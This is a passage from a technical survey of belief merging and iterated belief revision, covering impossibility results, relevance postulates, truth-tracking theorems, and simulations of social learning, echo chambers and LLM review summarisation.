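Suppose the community merges its members' views by adding up the numbers they assign to each world. When everyone learns φ, the totals of all φ-worlds fall by the same amount, so the order among these worlds doesn't change. If the members accept φ firmly enough, these worlds also come ahead of the rest, and the community reaches the same beliefs as if it had merged first and then learned φ. Adding the numbers requires a common scale, on which one member's 3 means the same as another's.

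Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, adapt Arrow's voting theorem to merging epistemic states. Their operators choose the best permitted worlds from a ranking for the whole community. If there are at least two atoms, three conditions force a dictatorship:

- **Standard domain.** Each member may rank any three worlds in any way, including ties.
- **Pareto.** If every member ranks w strictly above w′, so does the community.
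- **Independence.** The community's order of two worlds depends only on how each member orders those two.

The dictator is a member whose strict preferences the community always adopts. The other members can influence only the order of worlds that the dictator ranks equally.

As in the previous section's theorem, the proof shows that a coalition with power over one question also has power over others. Suppose a coalition can make the community rank w above w′ even when everyone else prefers w′. Now suppose the coalition ranks w above w′ and w′ above a third world w″, while everyone else ranks w′ above both w and w″. The community ranks w above w′ because of the coalition, and w′ above w″ by Pareto, so it ranks w above w″. This holds however the members outside the coalition order w and w″, so by independence the coalition can always impose w over w″. Repeating such steps gives it power over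 every pair of worlds.

Plain belief bases do not satisfy standard domain, because single formulas cannot represent enough rankings. With two atoms, any three of the four worlds can be ranked in nine ways with a single world at the top. An operator that gives each formula one ranking, with that formula's models on top, can produce at most seven of these. Six come from formulas that have exactly one of the three worlds as a model, with or without the fourth world, and one comes from the formula whose only model is the fourth.

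Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez also leave out the fairness postulate IC4, because it would exclude some reasonable compromises. In their example, Anne ranks four routes w₁ to w₄ from best to worst, while Bob prefers w₄ and is indifferent among the others. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez consider w₁ sensible because it is Anne's favourite and not so bad for Bob, whereas w₄ is Anne's last choice. IC4 depends only on the favourites, so it would forbid choosing w₁ alone.

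One way to avoid a dictator is to number the levels of each ranking and add the numbers, but this violates independence. Suppose one member ranks the worlds x, y, z, u from best to worst, and another ranks them y, x, z, u. Counting levels from 0, x and y tie with a total of 1 each. If the second member moves z between y and x, the total for x rises to 2 and y wins, although neither member has changed their order of x and y. This is reasonable if the extra level means that the second member now finds x much less plausible than y, but the community can't tell from the ranking alone whether it does.

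### Relevance against repeated revision

A community that keeps learning also needs a rule for changing its ranking after each discovery. The AGM postulates barely constrain this rule. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates, which the table below gives both as conditions on beliefs and as conditions on the ranking. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki proved in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (2008) that Parikh's axiom (P) is inconsistent with each of the four.

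An example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez shows how (P) conflicts with DP2. A circuit contains an adder and a multiplier. An agent with no information about either learns that both work, a ∧ b, and then that the multiplier does not, ¬b. Under (P), the agent must still believe that the adder works, since the news is only about the multiplier. But ¬b contradicts a ∧ b, so DP2 requires the agent to hold the same beliefs as if it had learned only ¬b, which would leave it with no view on the adder.

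For the other postulates, suppose an agent ranks the worlds 11, 01, 10, 00 from best to worst.

| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ranking | News that causes the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP1 | If later news implies earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference. | Worlds that the news permits keep their order. | ¬(a ∧ b) |
| DP2 | If later news contradicts earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference. | Worlds that the news excludes keep their order. | ¬a ∧ b |
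| DP3 | If the later news alone would lead to belief in the earlier, the agent believes the earlier after hearing both. | A permitted world ahead of an excluded one stays ahead. | Exactly one of a and b |
| DP4 | If the later news alone would not lead the agent to reject the earlier, hearing both does not either. | A permitted world at least level with an excluded one does not fall behind it. | Exactly one of a and b |

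In each row, the agent believes 01 after the news. World 00 differs from 01 only on b, while 10 differs on both atoms, so (P) now requires 00 to rank above 10. But 10 ranked above 00 before the news, and the postulate in each row prevents 00 from moving above it.

Peppas and colleagues' result used three atoms and one belief base. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) extends it to every base that splits into separate topics. For each such base, (P) conflicts with all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates under some ranking, and with DP2 under every ranking. Dalal's operator therefore violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, since it satisfies (P), and Spohn's rule violates (P), since it satisfies those postulates.

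Aravanis and colleagues suspect that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates cover too much. In one of Darwiche and Pearl's own examples, a woman seems smart and rich. We then get evidence that she isn't smart, and later evidence that she is, but we should believe throughout that she is rich. (P) gives this result without a special rule for repeated revision, because the two beliefs are unrelated. The argument is convincing for such examples, but Aravanis and colleagues don't claim that relevance can replace a theory of repeated revision.

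Delgrande and Jin's defence of DP2, discussed by Chandler and Booth (2025) in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, distinguishes two ways the agent could have received the news about the circuit. If the agent learnt a and b as separate statements, later news against b contradicts only one of them, and the agent can keep a. If the agent learnt a ∧ b as a single statement, DP2 still applies. The distinction makes sense when a single report must be accepted or rejected as a whole, for example because it comes from one informant. But the result then depends on how someone divides the news into statements, just as pooling depends on how the sources divide their beliefs.

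### Splitting the ranking

Kern-Isberner and Brewka apply the idea of separate topics to the ranking and not just to the beliefs at its top. They restrict a ranking to one topic as in the strong form of (P), ranking each partial world by its best complete extension. A ranking splits into topics if, whenever two worlds differ on only one topic, their order is the same as in the ranking restricted to that topic. They then state two postulates for a ranking that splits and news that consists of one statement for each topic:

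- **MR.** Revising the whole ranking and then restricting it to a topic gives the same result as restricting it first and then revising by the news about that topic.
- **Pit.** The revised ranking still splits into the same topics.

Neither postulate implies the other, since MR is only about the parts and Pit doesn't specify what the revised parts should be. Kern-Isberner and Brewka show that c-revisions, which use Spohn's numbers, satisfy versions of both along with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. A c-revision adds a penalty to a world's number for each new statement it contradicts, then lowers all the numbers equally so that the best world has 0.

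This calculation shows how the conflict is avoided. An agent believes a ∧ b, and each world starts with one point per false atom. The agent then learns ¬a and b, either separately or as one conjunction. In both cases, the penalties are the smallest that make the agent accept the new information.

| World | Before | ¬a and b learnt separately | ¬a ∧ b learnt as one statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
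| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The agent believes 01 either way. If it next learns ¬b, it moves to 00 in the separate case and keeps ¬a. In the other case it moves to 10 and believes a again, which violates (P). But the ranking in the last column no longer splits, because ¬a ranks above a when b is true and below it when b is false, so MR and Pit don't apply to the next revision. Kern-Isberner and Brewka reconcile relevance with repeated revision by requiring relevance in fewer cases than Parikh does.

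### Merging the parts back together

Revising a ranking topic by topic saves computation, as merging topic by topic does. In *Merging Marginalized Total Preorders* (2025), Hahn, Kern-Isberner and colleagues study a method that divides a ranking by topic, revises each part separately and then merges the parts. They work with rankings without numbers, for which no earlier operator was known to satisfy both MR and Pit. They first give one that revises the ranking as a whole. It sorts worlds by how many new statements they contradict and breaks ties using the old ranking.

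Parts about separate topics can't contradict one another, so merging them differs from merging the views of several sources. Hahn and colleagues require that the merged ranking split into the original topics and that restricting it to a topic give back the original part. The merged ranking meets both requirements if it follows the parts wherever they agree. A world that is at least as good as another on every topic then ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better on some topic. The parts don't determine the order of two worlds that are each better on a different topic.

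The smallest case has two topics with one atom each. One part ranks a above ¬a, and the other ranks b above ¬b. World 11, where both atoms are true, must come first and 00 last, but the order of 10 and 01 is open. Hahn and colleagues describe two merging methods. Level-order merging numbers the levels in each part and adds each world's two numbers. Lexicographic merging gives one topic priority and uses the other only to break ties.

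| Method | Merged ranking, best first | Beliefs after learning ¬(a ∧ b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level-order | 11, then 10 and 01 tied, then 00 | Exactly one of a and b |
| Lexicographic, a first | 11, 10, 01, 00 | a ∧ ¬b |
| Lexicographic, b first | 11, 01, 10, 00 | ¬a ∧ b |

All three rankings have the same parts and support the same current beliefs. They also give the same beliefs after any news that consists of a separate statement about each topic, since the best permitted world combines the best permitted choice on each topic. They differ only when the news connects the topics, as "not both" does. In a larger example with three atoms, Hahn and colleagues obtain three different merged rankings from the same revised parts. None of them matches the ranking obtained by revising the whole directly, though all four rankings support the same beliefs.

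Level-order merging treats one step down on either topic as equally serious, but the separate rankings of the topics don't justify this. Hahn and colleagues suggest lexicographic merging when differences on one topic matter far more than differences on the other, but someone has to supply that information. A scientific community with specialist panels can lack the same information. Suppose one panel supports a theory of how galaxies form and another supports a method for estimating their age. If a telescope observation shows that the theory and the method can't both be right, the panels' separate rankings don't determine which one the community should give up.

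## Unreliable sources: whether merging gives accurate results, in theorems and experiments

The IC postulates specify how a merged base should relate to the sources' beliefs, but they do not address whether those beliefs are true. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, therefore distinguish two aims. Under the synthesis view, merging should produce the base that best represents what the sources believe. Under the epistemic view, it should come as close as possible to the true state of the world. If three thermometers all read two degrees too high, their common reading represents the sources perfectly but is false. The epistemic view makes sense only for merging beliefs, since a group with conflicting goals has no "true goal" to discover.

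### The jury theorem

The classical argument that groups can find the truth is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, which is higher than for any single source. With eleven sources the probability is 0.922, and it approaches 1 as the number of sources grows.

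The theorem requires sources that are right more than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.247, so adding sources makes the result worse. The theorem also requires the sources to be independent. If two of the three sources copy the third, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as one source alone. According to Everaere and colleagues, later versions of the theorem allow some dependence, and others require only that the sources' average reliability exceed 0.5.

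List and Goodin extended the theorem to more than two possible answers. Each source names one world, and the group chooses the world that the most sources name. A source's probability of naming the true world need not be above one half, as long as the source is more likely to name the true world than any other single world.

### Which operators track the truth

A belief base can leave questions open and so allow several worlds. Everaere and colleagues therefore call a source reliable if the true world is more likely than any other world to satisfy its base. Requiring only that the true world usually satisfy the base would be too weak, because a source that believes only a tautology always meets that condition. They prove that if independent sources share the same probabilities and are reliable in this sense, the true world almost certainly satisfies more of their bases than any other world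 does once the group is large enough.

The proof uses the law of large numbers. Suppose the true world satisfies each base with probability 0.4 and every other world does so with probability at most 0.3. As the number of sources grows, the share of bases that each world satisfies approaches its probability, so it becomes almost certain that the true world's share is above the midpoint, 0.35, and every other world's share is below it. With 1,000 sources, the expected counts are 400 for the true world and at most 300 for any other, and each count typically deviates from its expected value by only about 15.

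The drastic operator selects the worlds that satisfy the most sources, so it finds the truth under these conditions. GMIN does too, because it chooses only among the worlds that the drastic operator selects. Everaere and colleagues make truth-tracking a postulate and show that only some IC operators satisfy it, so the nine IC postulates don't guarantee it.

The Hamming sum can fail, as in this small example. The true world is 11, and each source reports one world with the probabilities below.

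| World | Probability that a source names it | Average Hamming distance from a source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 (true) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 00 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1.3 |

In a large group, the Hamming sum selects 10, because 60% of the sources wrongly believe that the second atom is false. GMAX also selects 10, because it is the only world that differs from every source on at most one atom. The drastic operator selects 11.

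The drastic operator can do much worse than the Hamming sum when the sources' errors on different atoms are independent. Suppose eleven sources report on ten atoms, and each source has a 0.7 chance of being right about each atom. A given source is right about all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so the chance that at least one of the eleven is completely right is only 27%. If none is, the drastic operator rules out the true world. The Hamming sum decides each atom by majority, so it gets 9.2 of the ten right on average and all ten right 44% of the time.

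The drastic operator would still identify the true world eventually, since that remains the most likely single report, but it would need far more sources. Everaere and colleagues simulated how quickly it converges and found that it usually did not need very many. The number depends on how much more likely a source is to report the true world than any other, and this difference is tiny when there are many independent atoms. The Hamming sum is therefore the better choice for beliefs about many unrelated topics, if sources are usually right about each topic. This gives the relevance condition some support on grounds of accuracy, since merging each topic separately prevents an error on one from discrediting a correct belief about another.

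Consensus operators, which never contradict a source, cannot track the truth when sources make mistakes. If each source names one world and every wrong world has some chance of being named, a large enough group will name all of them, so the merged result can't exclude any. Pooling has the same problem if each source writes its beliefs as a single formula.

### When nobody knows who is reliable

The jury theorem depends on assumptions about reliability that may not be available. Liberatore's example of scenarios A, B and C showed that unknown reliability is different from equal reliability, since equal weights select B alone with no evidence that the two sources are equally reliable. *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (Liberatore, 2022) compares assuming equal weights to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to events whose probabilities are unknown.

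Suppose an urn contains twenty yellow balls and forty others, which are either all blue or all green. Assigning each colour a probability of 1/3 is acceptable for a single draw. But if we draw a ball, put it back and draw again, treating the urn as if it held twenty balls of each colour would wrongly give a 1/3 chance of drawing the same colour twice. The actual chance is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, whether the forty balls are blue or green. We can find this by considering the two cases separately, without guessing which is more likely.

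Liberatore's remedy of trying every combination of positive weights follows the same reasoning, and it leaves A, B and C all possible. The method can also use partial information about reliability. Suppose a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an allergist disagree about a patient, and whichever of them has the right kind of disease in mind is probably right about everything. We can then give each doctor in turn more weight than the other two combined. If no source is much more reliable than another, we can limit how much the weights differ. For example, if no vaccine expert can have more than twice the weight of another, the three who consider vaccine A effective outweigh the one dissenter by at least 3 to 2, so merging concludes that it is effective.

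These limits matter because we may know that sources are better than chance without knowing which is best. Suppose one of three independent sources is right with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. The majority is right with probability 0.792, compared with 0.7 for a source picked at random. Under unlimited weights, merging gives an answer only when all three agree, which happens 34% of the time, and that answer is right in 95% of those cases. This cautious method is better when a wrong answer is much worse than none, and the majority is better when an answer is required. Following the majority can therefore be reasonable without assuming that the sources are equally reliable, though Liberatore is right that ignorance does not justify equal weights.

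### Groups that keep learning

The previous section compared merging before a single discovery with merging after it. A group that keeps receiving evidence might recover from an early mistake, or merging might prevent the group from using what its members learn.

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, studies a single agent that receives all the true observations and no false ones. It proves that two revision methods, conditioning and lexicographic revision, let the agent learn everything that can be learned from such observations, given a suitable initial ranking of possible worlds. Conditioning deletes the worlds that contradict an observation, while lexicographic revision keeps every world but moves those compatible with the observation ahead of the rest.

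Gierasimczuk and Skafte (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, extend this to groups. The members start with the same ranking and receive different true observations, which together include every true one. If they use conditioning, the group can merge by keeping only the worlds that no member has deleted. The group then converges on the truth in exactly the cases where a single agent with all the observations would, because it doesn't matter which member deletes a world or when.

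Lexicographic revision is harder to combine with merging. Suppose there are two worlds, s and t, and s is the true one. Observation p is possible in both worlds, but q is possible only in s. The members start by preferring t, because if t were true, no observation could correct a preference for s. Member 1 observes p and q and comes to prefer s, while members 2 and 3 observe only p and still prefer t. If the group keeps only the comparisons that all members agree on, it has no preference between the worlds. If it follows the majority, it selects t permanently, even though member 1 has conclusive evidence for s.

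The majority fails here because members 2 and 3 have no evidence for t and only repeat the initial assumption. If each member reported only what the observations had ruled out, the bases would be s for member 1 and "s or t" for the other two. These are compatible, so IC2 would give s. The group can avoid the error by merging its members' evidence instead of their conclusions.

Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose another repair, in which changes from the shared initial ranking take priority. One member who has learned something then overrules any number who have not. They conjecture that this always works with lexicographic revision when all observations are true. It can fail when observations contain errors. If t is true and one member has wrongly observed q while another has observed its absence, the merged ranking follows the error because only the error changed the initial ranking. The group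 can solve this by giving priority to the member with the correction, but it has to know which member that is.

Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, prove that a single agent using any of a class of improvement operators converges on the truth despite errors, if it receives enough correct information. These operators make new information more plausible without necessarily accepting it at once, so a single false report does less damage.

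### Imprecise fusion among simulated agents

*Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, August 2026) tests whether a group learns better if its members sometimes weaken their beliefs even when those beliefs don't contradict one another. The simulated agents try to discover the truth values of two atoms, so each belief is a non-empty set of the four possible worlds. In every round, an agent that is still uncertain may receive evidence, which is wrong about each atom with a fixed probability. Agents then meet in random pairs, and each pair adopts a combined belief.

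The combination depends on how similar the two agents' beliefs are, measured as the number of worlds both allow divided by the number at least one allows. If the similarity is above a threshold γ, the agents keep only the worlds they both allow. Otherwise they keep every world that either allows. With γ = 0, this is the drastic operator for two sources. A higher threshold violates IC2. For example, if one agent allows the worlds 11 and 10 and the other allows 11 and 01, IC2 requires them to keep only 11. Their similarity is 1/3, so with γ = 1/3 they keep all three worlds.

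Liu and colleagues first modelled a very large population with equations. They varied how often agents received evidence and how often agents met each other, then measured the share of settings in which the only stable agreement was on the true world.

| Error rate of the evidence | γ = 0 | γ from 1/3 to below 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Over 70% | Over 70% |
| 0.3 | About 30% | About 50% |

They also started 97% of the population with a belief that was wrong about both atoms. With an error rate of 0.4 and equal chances of receiving evidence and meeting another agent, γ = 0 led the population to agree on the false belief. With γ = 1/3 it became less certain for a while and then agreed on the truth. With γ = 3/4 it never reached agreement, even when 97% of the agents started with the true belief.

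Simulations with 100, 200 and 400 agents, averaged over 50 runs per setting, gave similar results when 85% or 70% of the agents started with a wrong belief. Moderate imprecision helped more in larger groups. But when agents received evidence often and met rarely, they learned well with either method. When most agents started with the truth, imprecision could slow agreement.

This is evidence against applying IC2 at every meeting, but not against using it to merge a set of independent reports once. Agents in the simulation stop looking for evidence when they become certain, so premature certainty is especially harmful. After repeated meetings, two agents may also agree only because they have both copied the same error. The model has just two atoms and lets any agent meet any other, so it doesn't test whether a dispute about one topic damages beliefs about another.

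### Belief exchange and echo chambers

People usually choose whom to listen to. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) simulated 100 agents with 400 links between them. Each agent had beliefs about three atoms and an opinion between 0 and 1 on a topic such as building a tram line. In each of 5,000 rounds, about half the agents updated their views. They merged their beliefs with those of sufficiently similar neighbours, using the Hamming sum with no constraint, and moved their opinions towards those neighbours' average. They could also drop a neighbour whose views were too different and link to another agent chosen at random.

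Kataoka and colleagues counted a group as an echo chamber if it met four conditions. At least half of its members' links stayed inside the group, and every member could influence every other through some chain of links. Its members had the same beliefs or almost exactly the same opinion, and their differences had never increased while the group existed. The table gives averages per run from the corrected version of November 2026.

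| What agents exchanged | Belief echo chambers | Agents in them | Opinion echo chambers | Agents in them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions only | – | – | 1.71 | 97.2% |
| Beliefs only | 1.91 | 70.9% | – | – |
| Both | 2.41 | 67.0% | 2.59 | 85.7% |
| Both, kept coherent | 2.85 | 69.5% | 1.97 | 19.3% |

In the last row, agents also adjusted their beliefs and opinions to cohere with each other, using shared values that determined which worlds were desirable. The original version reported that this increased both belief and opinion echo chambers, but a coding mistake had made all its echo-chamber figures wrong. After the correction, five of the six predictions still held. The sixth failed because coherence reduced the average number of opinion echo chambers. Across 1,400 matched pairs of runs, Kataoka and colleagues found that coherence increased the number of belief echo chambers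 in 660 pairs and reduced it in 363, while it reduced the number of opinion echo chambers in 898.

The Hamming sum satisfies all nine IC postulates and the relevance condition, so agents can merge rationally at every step and still end up in separate groups that disagree. More tolerant agents formed fewer echo chambers. The experiment can't show that the operator caused the separation, because the agents also ignored and replaced dissimilar neighbours, and Kataoka and colleagues tested no other merging operator. The simulation contains no true world and no evidence, so it also can't show whether merging makes beliefs more accurate. The results do illustrate a danger in later merging such a population's beliefs, because seventy agents who have copied one another are not seventy independent sources, and the jury theorem gives no reason to trust their majority.

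### Summaries of conflicting reviews

The third experiment tests the synthesis view. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, January 2026) used merging to summarise film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The data covered 914 films, with about 94 reviews each. A large language model first extracted each critic's positive or negative views on seven aspects, including the plot, the performances and the film's overall success. The researchers merged these views using the Hamming sum, with no constraint, and a language model turned the result into a short summary.

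Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with methods in which the language model had to resolve the disagreements itself. In one, Fusion-of-N, the model combined all the reviews directly. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10 on five criteria, including contrast, meaning how clearly a summary expresses disagreements among the reviewers.

| Model writing the summary | Contrast with Fusion-of-N | Contrast with merging first |
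| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |

Merging greatly helped the two LLaMA models but made little difference to the Qwen models. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, scored 6.66 when it combined the reviews directly and 5.35 when it applied Fusion-of-N to the merged views. Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries of 50 films for which the methods had given clearly different results, and their judgements mostly matched the scores.

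Part of the improvement probably comes from giving weak models an easier task. For one film, both LLaMA models responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. After merging, they had to summarise only seven short statements. Separating the effect of merging from that of shorter input would require giving the models an equally short list produced without merging.

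With no constraint and one atom for each aspect, merging by the Hamming sum is a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting. If 60 critics like the plot and 34 dislike it, the merged base contains only that the plot is good, just as it would if all 94 liked it. The merged base can record disagreement about an aspect only when the two sides tie. Summaries may therefore score well on contrast partly because they praise one aspect and criticise another, such as "strong performances" but a "shallow plot", rather than because they report that critics disagreed.

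The experiment shows that merging can make weak models' summaries more reliable, but it provides little evidence about the postulates. It uses only one operator and treats the seven aspects as unrelated, although a critic's view of a film's overall success presumably depends on the other six. A constraint connecting them would create the kind of conflict the three judges faced, and different operators could then summarize the same reviews differently.
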